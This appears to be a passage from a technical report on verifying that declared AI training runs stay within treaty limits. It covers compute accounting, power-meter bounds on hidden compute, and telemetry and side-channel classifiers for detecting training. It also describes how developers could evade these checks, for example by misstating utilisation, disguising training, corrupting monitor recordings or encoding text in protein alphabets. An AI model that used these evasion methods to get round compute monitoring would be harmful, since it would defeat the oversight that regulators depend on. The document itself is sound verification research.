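A protein model that gives each of the 20 amino acids an equal chance has a loss of 3.0 on each hidden amino acid. If it gives the correct one a 50 per cent chance, the loss falls to 0.69. The same line of code would train a model to predict hidden English words, so a verifier has to check the loss function together with the training data.

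The code for an honestly declared training run often contains several losses. According to *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025), AlphaFold 3 learns to remove noise from atom positions in single steps. During training it also runs 20 steps in a row and compares the result with the true structure, which teaches a separate part of the model to estimate the model's confidence. A reviewer has to trace every loss back to the data fields it uses, look for conditions that switch to a different loss on some batches, and find every call to another model. The verifier should also build the program from source, because a compiled library could contain any of these.

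The draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to confirm that the code uses only training techniques from an approved list. Since developers often adjust a run while it is under way, the inspectorate would approve a set of small changes in advance and require developers to report each one they make.

A verifier can review the code to see what it would do, then replay training steps to check whether that code produced the weights. As with undeclared data, an exact replay would expose any undeclared loss term that affected the replayed steps, but a replay that allows small numerical differences could miss a weak one.

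Reinforcement learning requires a longer declaration because it has no fixed set of correct answers. The model attempts a task, a program called the environment responds, and a reward function scores the result. A protein-design model, for example, might propose sequences and receive a higher reward for those that another model predicts are stable. The developer has to declare the environment, the reward function and every model either one uses. If a language model graded written explanations of the designs, the reward would favour good English.

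With the code and random seeds, the verifier can load a checkpoint, regenerate the attempts, score them and repeat the update. If the reward comes from laboratory measurements, the verifier cannot easily do this and would have to rely on records the developer committed to at the time. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrive in instalments, with a new seed for each. A similar scheme might suit reinforcement learning, but they leave that problem open.

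Even a complete check of the training objective does not show what the developer plans to do with the model. A structure-prediction loss measures how accurately a model predicts atom positions, and the resulting model could help design a medicine or a toxin. Two developers with opposite intentions could run the same code on the same data and get identical weights, so a verifier has to look for evidence of purpose in documents, interviews and inspections.

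## Reconciling data, model size, compute and energy

Checks on the data, the starting weights and the objective cover only the training that the developer declared. To find out whether the chips also did something else, a verifier can compare the number of operations the run needed with the number the chips could have performed. The first depends on the number of weights and the amount of data, and the second on the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Metered electricity use gives a further figure to compare. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

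### Counting the operations

Most large language models and many protein models are transformers, networks that spend most of their time multiplying numbers by large tables of weights. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual estimate of the compute that training one requires. It follows a single token, which in a protein model is typically one amino acid, through a training step:

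1. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or 2N for a model with N weights.
2. To work out how to change the weights, the training program goes back through the network. For each weight it does one multiplication and addition to pass the error to the previous layer, and another to find how much that weight contributed to the error. That adds 4N.
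3. One token therefore costs 6N operations. For D tokens, the total is

C = 6ND

D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a token that comes round three times counts three times.

The factor of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training public models, uses 6 but gives a typical range of 5 to 8. A run that the formula puts at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore typically fall between 0.83 and 1.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds another 2N FLOP per token. Developers also count N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study included them. A declaration has to state which convention it follows.

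Long sequences cause a larger error. A transformer also compares each token with others in the same sequence, and 6ND omits this computation because it uses no weights. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the comparisons add a fraction n ÷ 12d to the 6ND total, where n is the sequence length in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. For a model 8,192 values wide, sequences of 8,192 tokens add about eight per cent. With sequences of a million tokens, the comparisons would take more than ten times as much computation as 6ND includes.

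The formula 6ND fails for networks like AlphaFold, which keep a record for every pair of amino acids and update each pair using all the other amino acids in the protein. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the running time of AlphaFold and the similar ESMFold grows with the cube of the protein's length. Doubling a protein's length therefore multiplies the compute by about eight, whereas 6ND predicts that it would only double. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* reports that ESMFold sometimes ran out of memory on long proteins, so those over 1,000 amino acids were cut into pieces. To estimate the compute for such a network, a verifier needs the lengths of the proteins as well as their total number of amino acids.

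For sparse models, which send each token through only some of their weights, N should include only the weights active for each token, as in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active weights and 6 × 10²⁵ with all of them. A dishonest developer could use the higher figure to account for 18 times as much computing as the run needed.

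A verifier that has the code can avoid these problems by counting the operations in one training step and multiplying by the number of steps. For AlphaFold-type networks, it would have to do this for batches of different lengths. The formula is still useful as a first test of whether a declaration makes sense.

### Two published models

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, predicts hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function. Hayes and colleagues report that its largest version has 98.5 billion weights and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. EvolutionaryScale's website lists 771 billion unique tokens of training data. An inspector who put that number into the formula would get 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the reported total, and would have to ask what the other 6 × 10²³ FLOP were used for.

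In this case the run repeated its data. It had 430,000 steps of 4,194,304 tokens each, or 1.80 trillion tokens in total, and with that value of D the formula gives 1.07 × 10²⁴. Dividing 1.80 trillion by the 771 billion tokens in the dataset suggests that the run used each token 2.3 times on average. However, the 771 billion counts a protein's sequence, structure and annotation tokens separately, although the model processes them together. The run therefore probably used the average protein more than three times.

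An inspector can also check N, the number of weights. In a standard transformer, N is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. ESM3 has 216 layers and a width of 6,144, so the formula gives 97.8 billion weights, within one per cent of the declared figure.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a model of DNA in which each token is one letter of the genetic code. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report 40.3 billion weights, 9.3 trillion tokens and 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, which agrees with 6ND. Their estimate ignores passage length, although the last stage of training used passages of up to a million letters. The error is smaller than it would be for an ordinary transformer, because Evo 2 replaces most comparisons between tokens with an operation that takes less compute.

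| | ESM3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 98.5 billion | 40.3 billion |
| Size of the dataset | 771 billion unique tokens | 8.84 trillion DNA letters |
| Tokens processed (D) | 1.80 trillion | 9.3 trillion |
| 6ND | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Reported compute | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Evo 2 and ESM3 both exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement and would have needed an exemption. An inspector checking the Evo 2 paper (Brixi et al.) would also have found two discrepancies. Its table of comparable models lists ESM3 with 771 billion tokens and 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the row inconsistent. The paper also gives 8.7 trillion tokens for the main stage of Evo 2's training, which matches 516,000 steps of 16.8 million tokens, but its breakdown of that stage by passage length totals only 7.7 trillion.

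The missing trillion tokens are probably an error in the table, since the step count supports the higher total. But an inspector who found the same gap in a declaration would have to investigate it, because training this model on a trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the draft's limit on further training of an existing model.

The abstract of the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds the training data from 9.3 trillion letters to 9 trillion. The difference corresponds to 7 × 10²² FLOP, seven times the level at which the draft requires a report. A declaration should therefore state the exact number of steps and tokens per step.

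The reported compute matches 6ND, but this is weak evidence that these runs took place as described, because the reported figures evidently come from the same formula. A verifier who wants an independent check has to look at the chips and the electricity they used.

### Chip-hours and electricity

The other side of the accounts starts from the hardware:

compute = peak rate × utilisation × running time × number of chips

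*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate this for every customer and check the total against the chip-hours they billed. The companies would report the results twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. This works best when the company has no interest in protecting the customer. A state that trains models in its own data centre produces both the logs and the bills, so a verifier would need its own chip count and meter.

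Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the figures for an H100, and that the run uses 40 per cent of that rate. The electricity needed for 10²⁴ FLOP then follows in three steps:

1. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
2. The run takes 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours.
3. At 0.7 kilowatts per chip, that comes to about 490 megawatt-hours.

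A thousand chips would take 29 days. The building's meter would record more energy than the chips use, because it also covers cooling, networking and the rest of each server.

Inspectors can count chips and look up their peak rate, so a dishonest developer has the most room to misstate utilisation. Suppose the developer declares 30 per cent utilisation for the protein run when the chips achieve 50 per cent. It books 926,000 chip-hours for a job that needs 556,000. In the other 370,000 chip-hours, the chips can perform another 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds of what the protein run needs. With a thousand chips, that leaves 15 of the 39 booked days for other work. A text model with seven billion weights could be trained on about 16 trillion tokens in that time, more than DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

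Honest runs can be slow for good reasons, so a low utilisation figure doesn't prove cheating. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) reports training a one-billion-weight model at about 450 trillion FLOP per second on each GB200, a newer Nvidia chip. The researchers explain that they chose settings to save memory so that the model would fit, and that the hardware could go faster. A verifier can time the declared code on the same kind of chip, which would expose a developer that lied about the speed, but not one that deliberately submitted slow code and ran a faster version. The verifier would also have to judge how fast a competent team could have made the program.

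Small errors in these accounts can matter too. Five per cent of 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a seven-billion-weight text model on about 1.2 trillion tokens (5 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹²), and is about 13 times the compute used for OPEN-1B. The same five per cent is about 24 megawatt-hours of electricity out of 490. If the meter covers the whole building, an operator could plausibly blame that difference on a warm month or a faulty cooling system.

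A counter built into each chip would remove the need to estimate utilisation, but the verifier would still have to trust the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such counters the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Every operation uses some energy, but an energy meter that the developer cannot touch could still miss some hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much it could miss if the developer tried to conceal that work. They assume that the verifier can trust every reading, while the developer controls everything that happens on the machine.

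The main difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of this variation comes from the number format. Even within the 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values the chip was multiplying. A small number of energy-intensive operations can therefore produce the same energy reading as a large number of efficient ones.

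Two limits still apply to the developer. One is the energy budget. The verifier can raise an alarm only when the reading exceeds the most that an honest run could have used. If the declared work cost less than that, the difference is available for hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) + uncertainty in the overhead] ÷ cost of a hidden operation

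The overhead is the power a chip draws apart from its arithmetic. On the A100 it was uncertain by about 41 watts, and the formula multiplies that uncertainty by the length of the run.

The other limit is capacity, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a share h of the machine's capacity, a share 1 − h remains. On an A100, hidden work in 8-bit numbers runs up to twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit numbers, so the hidden work can reach up to 2(1 − h) times the machine's 16-bit capacity.

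The developer has to stay within both limits, so the lower one caps the amount of hidden work. As h rises, the declared work provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less room for it, so the amount that the developer can hide peaks somewhere in between. For hidden 8-bit work, the peak is at h = 0.42, where the bound is 1.16 times the machine's full capacity over the period in the declared 16-bit format. A verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format therefore cannot rule out that much hidden work.

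That figure is an upper bound because it assumes that the developer can reach the most favourable value of every quantity at once. To test how much work could be hidden on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. Every run with hidden work passed the meter's test, and the hidden work took up between 0.19 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

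The bound falls as the verifier learns more or makes further assumptions:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to those above | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Meter readings and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under the same operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
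| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The first improvement depends on knowing the chip's clock speed during the original run. A chip uses less energy per operation at a lower voltage, and the voltage changes with the clock speed. Nobody can yet observe the clock speed reliably from outside, and without knowing it, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The bound of 0.34 also includes an assumed allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the developer's. If those differences were as large as they might be between manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

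The step to 0.071 depends on what the developer wants to hide. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments computed nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues also measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a public language model, running on real text. They found that its operations used about five times as much energy, but they do not claim that all useful work needs at least that much. Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, and a trusted measurement of it would lower the bound to 0.030.

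The verifier could instead assume that any hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, which lowers the first row from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable because they do not expect 8-bit integers to produce a frontier model. But Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a working language model, mostly in 8-bit integers, so the assumption is riskier if the verifier is also concerned about models well below the frontier.

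All these measurements were taken on one type of chip, using the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. The researchers could not control the chip's clock, so a developer that could might hide more. They have not extended the bound to a whole data centre, where a developer could also choose how to distribute work among thousands of chips.

The bound on hidden work is a share of the machine's capacity, which can be much larger than the compute the developer declared. If the A100 figures held for the protein run and its chips ran at half their peak rate, the capacity would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the declared amount. Under the strictest conditions, the bound would be about five per cent of capacity, or 10²³ FLOP. This is ten per cent of the declared run, at the upper end of the range that the verifier needs to detect. If the verifier had only the meter and the number format,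 the bound would rise to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the declared run.

Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. If the developer skipped half of the protein training and used the saved electricity to train a text model, the reading could still match what the verifier expected, and the bound would not apply. The verifier therefore has to confirm the declared work by replay or cryptographic proof before it can use the meter to bound undeclared work.

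### Idle capacity in slow runs

The capacity limit falls to zero when h reaches 1, because a fully occupied machine has no room for hidden work. In real training runs, h stays well below 1, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The slower the declared run, the more hidden work the chips could have done.

The most exact form of replay would leave more room for hidden work because it slows the declared run. At OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, the protein run's utilisation would drop from 50 to 10 per cent, and the chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP at their peak rate over the longer running time. By the same formula, again with the A100 figures, hidden work could reach about 4 × 10²³ FLOP even under the strictest conditions, four times as much as in the faster run. With only the meter and the number format, it could reach nearly five times the compute of the declared run.

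Some of this capacity may not be free, because reproducible software can keep a chip busy with extra operations that do not count towards the 10²⁴. The verifier can measure this overhead by running the software. However, a matching hash proves that the chips produced the right result, but not how long they took. A developer with a faster program that rounded identically would pass the replay and could use the remaining time for other work.

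Verifiers therefore have a reason to prefer replay on identical chips, which slows training much less. If a slow method is unavoidable, the developer could declare other work to fill the gaps, but verifiers would then have to check that work too.

### Additions and substitutions

Reconciliation measures the amount of computing, not its content. If the developer replaces five per cent of the protein tokens with text tokens and leaves the passage lengths unchanged, then N, D, the FLOP count, the chip-hours and the expected electricity all stay the same. The accounts still balance, although the developer has used 5 × 10²² FLOP to train on text. A verifier has to find such a substitution by inspecting the data and replaying the training steps. Inferring the type of work a chip is doing from its power readings is a separate problem.

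Replaying the transcript cannot detect extra training that the developer left out of it, but that training uses chip-hours and electricity beyond what the declared run needs. Whether a verifier notices depends on how much training was added. With the A100 figures and the strictest conditions, the developer of the protein run could still hide about 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a seven-billion-weight model on 2.4 trillion tokens of text.

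## Recognising undeclared work from chip power and telemetry

Total energy use is weak evidence about hidden work because, as Kimpson and colleagues showed, very different computations can use the same energy. Changes in power draw from moment to moment may be more informative. The weight update at the end of each training step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, which leaves the arithmetic units largely idle, so power draw dips. Inference, which means running a finished model, has no backward pass or weight update, so it lacks this particular dip.

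Scher and Thiergart described two ways to use such patterns. The verifier can collect examples of permitted and forbidden work on its own chips and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into categories. In a signature check, inspectors instead record the developer's chips during the declared work and later flag anything that departs from those recordings. This requires no examples of cheating, but the inspectors must record every kind of work the developer declares.

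### Classifiers that recognise training

Nvidia chips constantly report telemetry, such as their power use, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, it correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2 per cent of the time, but it mistook 3.1 per cent of the other work for training. If those errors were spread evenly, a chip doing no training would trigger a false alarm about every 16 minutes.

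The classifier was also over 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work from types of chip that it had not seen. Disguised training was harder to recognise. For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. It caught every disguise that it had trained on, but its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest new ones, which they designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. A state could keep its disguise secret until it needed it, so the accuracy against new disguises is the relevant measure for a verifier.

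A hostile developer could also falsify the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on tamper-resistant counters and signed reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses this approach. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that remain usable when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. Its timing measurements can indicate how heavily a chip is in use, which is less specific than recognising training.

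An external probe does not rely on the developer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and sampled the current about ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier correctly labelled 97 per cent of the recordings as training, inference or other work, although it had not been trained on recordings of the same models. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The probe could sample much more slowly, since accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 samples a second.

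Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in current during a weight update raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. They wrote the rule for that disguise, so this result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a fifth.

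### Comparing the current with recordings of declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested a signature check on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. All the AI work used a single language model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The check works as follows:

1. The verifier records the current during each kind of declared work and cuts the recordings into five-second windows.
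2. It describes each window by 25 numbers that capture the rhythm and frequencies of the current but not its overall strength.
3. It fits an isolation forest to these numbers. This program divides the data at random again and again, and gives a high score to any window that a few divisions are enough to separate from the rest.
4. It sets a threshold that five per cent of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings exceed.
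5. During monitoring, it raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained hidden training under each of the five disguises tested. On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among ordinary text generation. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

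The chip generated text for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms during that half hour, but a test that short is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 an hour. The disguises also did not adapt to the check, and they did not include the one on which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had performed worst.

A classifier trained on the same chip, with examples of both declared work and training, also found all 188 bursts, but the signature check needs no such examples. Two classifiers trained elsewhere, which Kimpson rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, did worse on the new recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the chip with inference.

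### Testing the monitor with known training

A signature check depends on good recordings. If inspectors forget to record a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises alarms whenever the chip does that work. In one test, the recordings covered only text generation, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. Such constant alarms make the monitor useless, but they at least let the verifier see that something is wrong.

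Other faults give no sign that the monitor has failed. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the set that defined normal work, the idle windows scored as unusual and pushed the threshold so high that hidden training fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on declared work, so its output looked the same as it would for an honest developer. Recordings corrupted with training had the same effect, and a fairly small share was enough. Inspectors therefore have to control the chip while they record it.

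Recordings should also span several days. When a smaller test used recordings from a single session, it flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of that session. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the permitted work on the verifier's own chips instead. That would keep the developer away from the recordings, but signatures recorded on one chip would then have to match the same work on another.

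The verifier can find a silent fault by running a positive control, in which the chip runs a known training workload and the verifier checks that the alarm goes off. In Kimpson's tests, the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single control run would have exposed the fault.

However, an easy control can give false reassurance. In one of the corrupted cases, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training but missed a disguised run entirely. The controls therefore have to include training disguised to look as much like the declared work as a cheat might make it. The verifier has to imagine those disguises to test for them, which brings back some of the guesswork a signature check was meant to avoid.

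An alarm does not prove that the developer trained a model, even if the monitor is working, because the monitor also flagged runs that computed weight updates and then discarded them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation.

### When the declared work is itself training

All three studies aim to detect training. The developer of a protein model has already declared that its chips are training, so a classifier that detects training on those chips gives the verifier no new information. The classifier is more useful on chips that the developer has declared idle or reserved for inference. If the developer books 39 days for a job that needs 24 and claims that the chips spent the other 15 waiting, a monitor could show whether they were training during that time.

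Detecting text inside the declared run is much harder, because the chip performs the same operations on words as on amino acids if the batches have the same shape. Scher and Thiergart expected high-level chip activity to be largely independent of the data, so a model would look much the same answering questions about sport as about cybersecurity. One of their examples of an approved signature is training GPT-2 "on different data distributions", which is broad enough that it would, by design, match training on either protein sequences or text.

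No published study appears to have used power or telemetry to distinguish training on one kind of data from training on another. The closest is *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which labelled 3,430 training jobs by network design. The 26 designs included image models, two language models and graph networks such as SchNet, which chemists use to predict the properties of molecules. The best classifier identified the design correctly 93 per cent of the time from about a minute of telemetry. Nobody in that study was trying to hide anything, and the labels described the network rather than the data. Such a classifier might detect a second model of a different design on the protein developer's chips, but it has not been shown to detect whether the declared model is being trained on English text.

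One of Kimpson's tests with corrupted recordings suggests that, if training were the declared work, recordings of one training run could make the monitor accept another. Once the definition of normal work included some ordinary training, the check stopped flagging any part of a separate ordinary training run, but it still flagged every window of a run that trained only a small add-on to the model. Both runs used the same language model, so the test does not show whether the check would distinguish a protein model from a language model.

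Data can affect power in principle, since the energy an operation uses depends partly on the values being multiplied. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which power traces revealed information about a model's inputs as well as its design. In sparse models, the data may also affect speed, because they determine which of the model's specialised parts, or experts, are used. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that, with total arithmetic held constant, the speed of one operation in such a model fell from about 96 to 89 per cent of the maximum as the work became concentrated in fewer experts. Text and protein data might activate different experts, but nobody seems to have tested whether a meter could detect the difference.

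Researchers could test whether power and telemetry reveal undeclared text by training the same model on proteins alone, on text alone and on proteins with one or ten per cent text, keeping the batch shapes identical. They would have to repeat each run on several days to measure the ordinary variation between honest protein runs, because the difference between proteins and text must be larger than that. The weights also change during training, so the signature of an honest run may drift over three weeks. A developer that knew about the test would try to hide any visible difference, so researchers would have to measure detection again on runs designed to hide the text.

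### From single chips to clusters

Most of this evidence comes from single chips. Rahman and Tajdari also tested servers with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, but they did not test several servers working together. Large runs may be easier to recognise, because thousands of chips pause at the same time to exchange gradients, so the whole building's power use falls and rises.

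Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. Their program follows the rhythm of the training steps even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. With a one per cent false alarm rate, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second. The strongest disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still detected 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. In an experiment with a small language model, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent.

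These results concern a data centre that has declared inference. Kimpson and colleagues note that if some training is permitted, the program will detect that too, and the verifier will need other evidence to tell which run it has found. Their simulated hidden run normally accounted for 90 per cent of the peak power of the AI work, and the smallest share they tested was 20 per cent. The verifier of the protein run is looking for text that takes up between one and ten per cent of the run.

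The protein run's steps may also be too slow for the program, which currently searches for rates between 0.3 and 1.7 steps a second. If the run had as many steps as ESM3's training, each would last about 4.6 seconds, a rate of about 0.2 steps a second. The program could search for lower rates, but it would have to analyse longer stretches of readings at a time.

Before a verifier could rely on any of this, researchers would have to repeat the tests on real clusters with an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but lack the equipment. The tests would need to include large models and the full range of permitted work, since other repetitive jobs can produce a rhythm like that of training. Researchers would also have to work out where to put the meters. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand on the grid can hide the rhythm from a meter outside the building, and nobody has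 yet tested the signature check with one probe shared among several chips.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires much longer tests. The half hour of text generation could not rule out a rate of 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip, which would mean more than one a second across 1,000 chips. To show with 95 per cent confidence that 1,000 chips would together cause no more than one false alarm a day, researchers would need about 3,000 chip-days of declared work without an alarm. They could collect those recordings in three days on a 1,000-chip cluster.

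## Architecture, tokenizer and input-output format as evidence of domain

A protein model and a text model usually have different lists of input and output symbols. A verifier can inspect those lists in minutes without rerunning any training. Power readings are less useful here, because they differ little between a model training on proteins and one training on English.

### How a model reads and writes

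A model computes with numbers, so it needs a way to turn its input into numbers and its results back into something readable. ESMC is a family of protein models that Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released in May 2026. According to Hugging Face's *ESMC* (2026), a guide for programmers, it works roughly like this:

1. The tokenizer, a small program outside the network, cuts the input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In ESMC, each amino acid is one token. The sequence MKT becomes 20, 15, 11, with a 0 to mark the start and a 2 to mark the end.
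2. The embedding table holds one row of weights for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up rows 20, 15 and 11. In the version with six billion weights, a row has 2,560 numbers.
3. The middle layers, which contain nearly all the weights, transform these rows.
4. The output layer gives every vocabulary entry a score at each position. The highest score is the model's best estimate of the amino acid there.

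The model cannot tell apart symbols that have no token of their own, and it cannot write a symbol that has no score.

Scientific models differ widely in their tokenizers and input-output formats. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes three genome models with different tokenizers. Evo 2 reads one letter of DNA at a time, DNABERT-2 reads fragments of varying length, and Nucleotide Transformer v2 reads mostly six letters at once. Its vocabulary has 4,107 tokens, of which 4,096 (4⁶) are the possible six-letter sequences of the four DNA letters. Global weather models typically have no vocabulary. They take a map of measurements such as temperature, pressure and wind, and return a map for a later time in the same layout. At quarter-degree spacing, such a map has 721 × 1,440 points, or just over a million.

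| Design | One unit of input | Possible values | Ordinary text as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC (proteins) | One amino acid | A few dozen symbols | Most capital letters, no spaces |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 (genomes) | Usually six DNA letters | 4,107 tokens | No |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | One byte | 256 byte values | Yes |
| Weather model | Measurements at one grid point | Continuous numbers | No |
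| Qwen3 (text) | A word or part of a word | 151,669 tokens | Yes |

The figure for Qwen3 comes from *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). Some text models have smaller vocabularies, such as Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens according to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024).

The architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the layers, is a poorer guide to the domain. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists METAGENE-1, a model trained on 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA that has the same architecture as the language model Llama 2. An inspector who saw only METAGENE-1's layers could therefore mistake it for a chatbot.

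### Writing English in amino acids

The one-letter codes for the 20 standard amino acids use every letter of the alphabet except B, J, O, U, X and Z, which make up about one in eight letters of ordinary English. A protein sequence can therefore contain "VERIFY" but not "PROTEIN", which has an O.

Protein tokenizers accept more than the 20 letters for the standard amino acids, because biologists also need codes for rare and uncertain ones. Meta's *ProteinGPT-Llama3 / esm /constants.py*, a code file for the ESM protein models, adds X, B, U, Z, O, a full stop and a hyphen. This covers every capital letter except J, and the hyphen can replace a space, so the tokenizer can encode English text such as THE-TREATY-LIMITS-TRAINING. Lower-case letters have no tokens, so when Hugging Face's guide passes ESMC the sentence "Hello, my dog is cute", apparently following a standard template, only the capital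 H, the code for histidine, would get its own token.

A verifier would spot capitals and hyphens at once, but a developer could use a less readable code. Two amino-acid letters form 20² = 400 pairs, more than the 256 values of a byte, so any computer file can be rewritten in amino-acid letters at two per byte. DNA letters can do the same at four per byte, since a string of four has 4⁴ = 256 possible values. Any alphabet with at least two symbols can encode any content, because longer strings can make up for a smaller alphabet.

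Learning text through a small alphabet does take more compute. A text tokenizer packs roughly four characters of English into each token, so a model that reads single letters needs about four times as many positions for the same text. The two-letter code needs about eight times as many, and the DNA code sixteen. By the formula 6ND, compute rises in proportion. Five per cent of the protein run's compute could train a seven-billion-weight text model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in the two-letter code those would cover only as much text as 150 billion ordinary tokens. Land and Bartolo note that models reading raw bytes exist but usually run considerably slower, which is one reason most developers still use tokenizers.

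A byte-level model can take any file as input without a special encoding, because every file is already a string of bytes. Evo 2's interface would accept web pages as readily as genomes. NVIDIA's *Config*, a reference page for software that prepares Evo 2's data, gives a default vocabulary size of 512, twice the 256 possible byte values.

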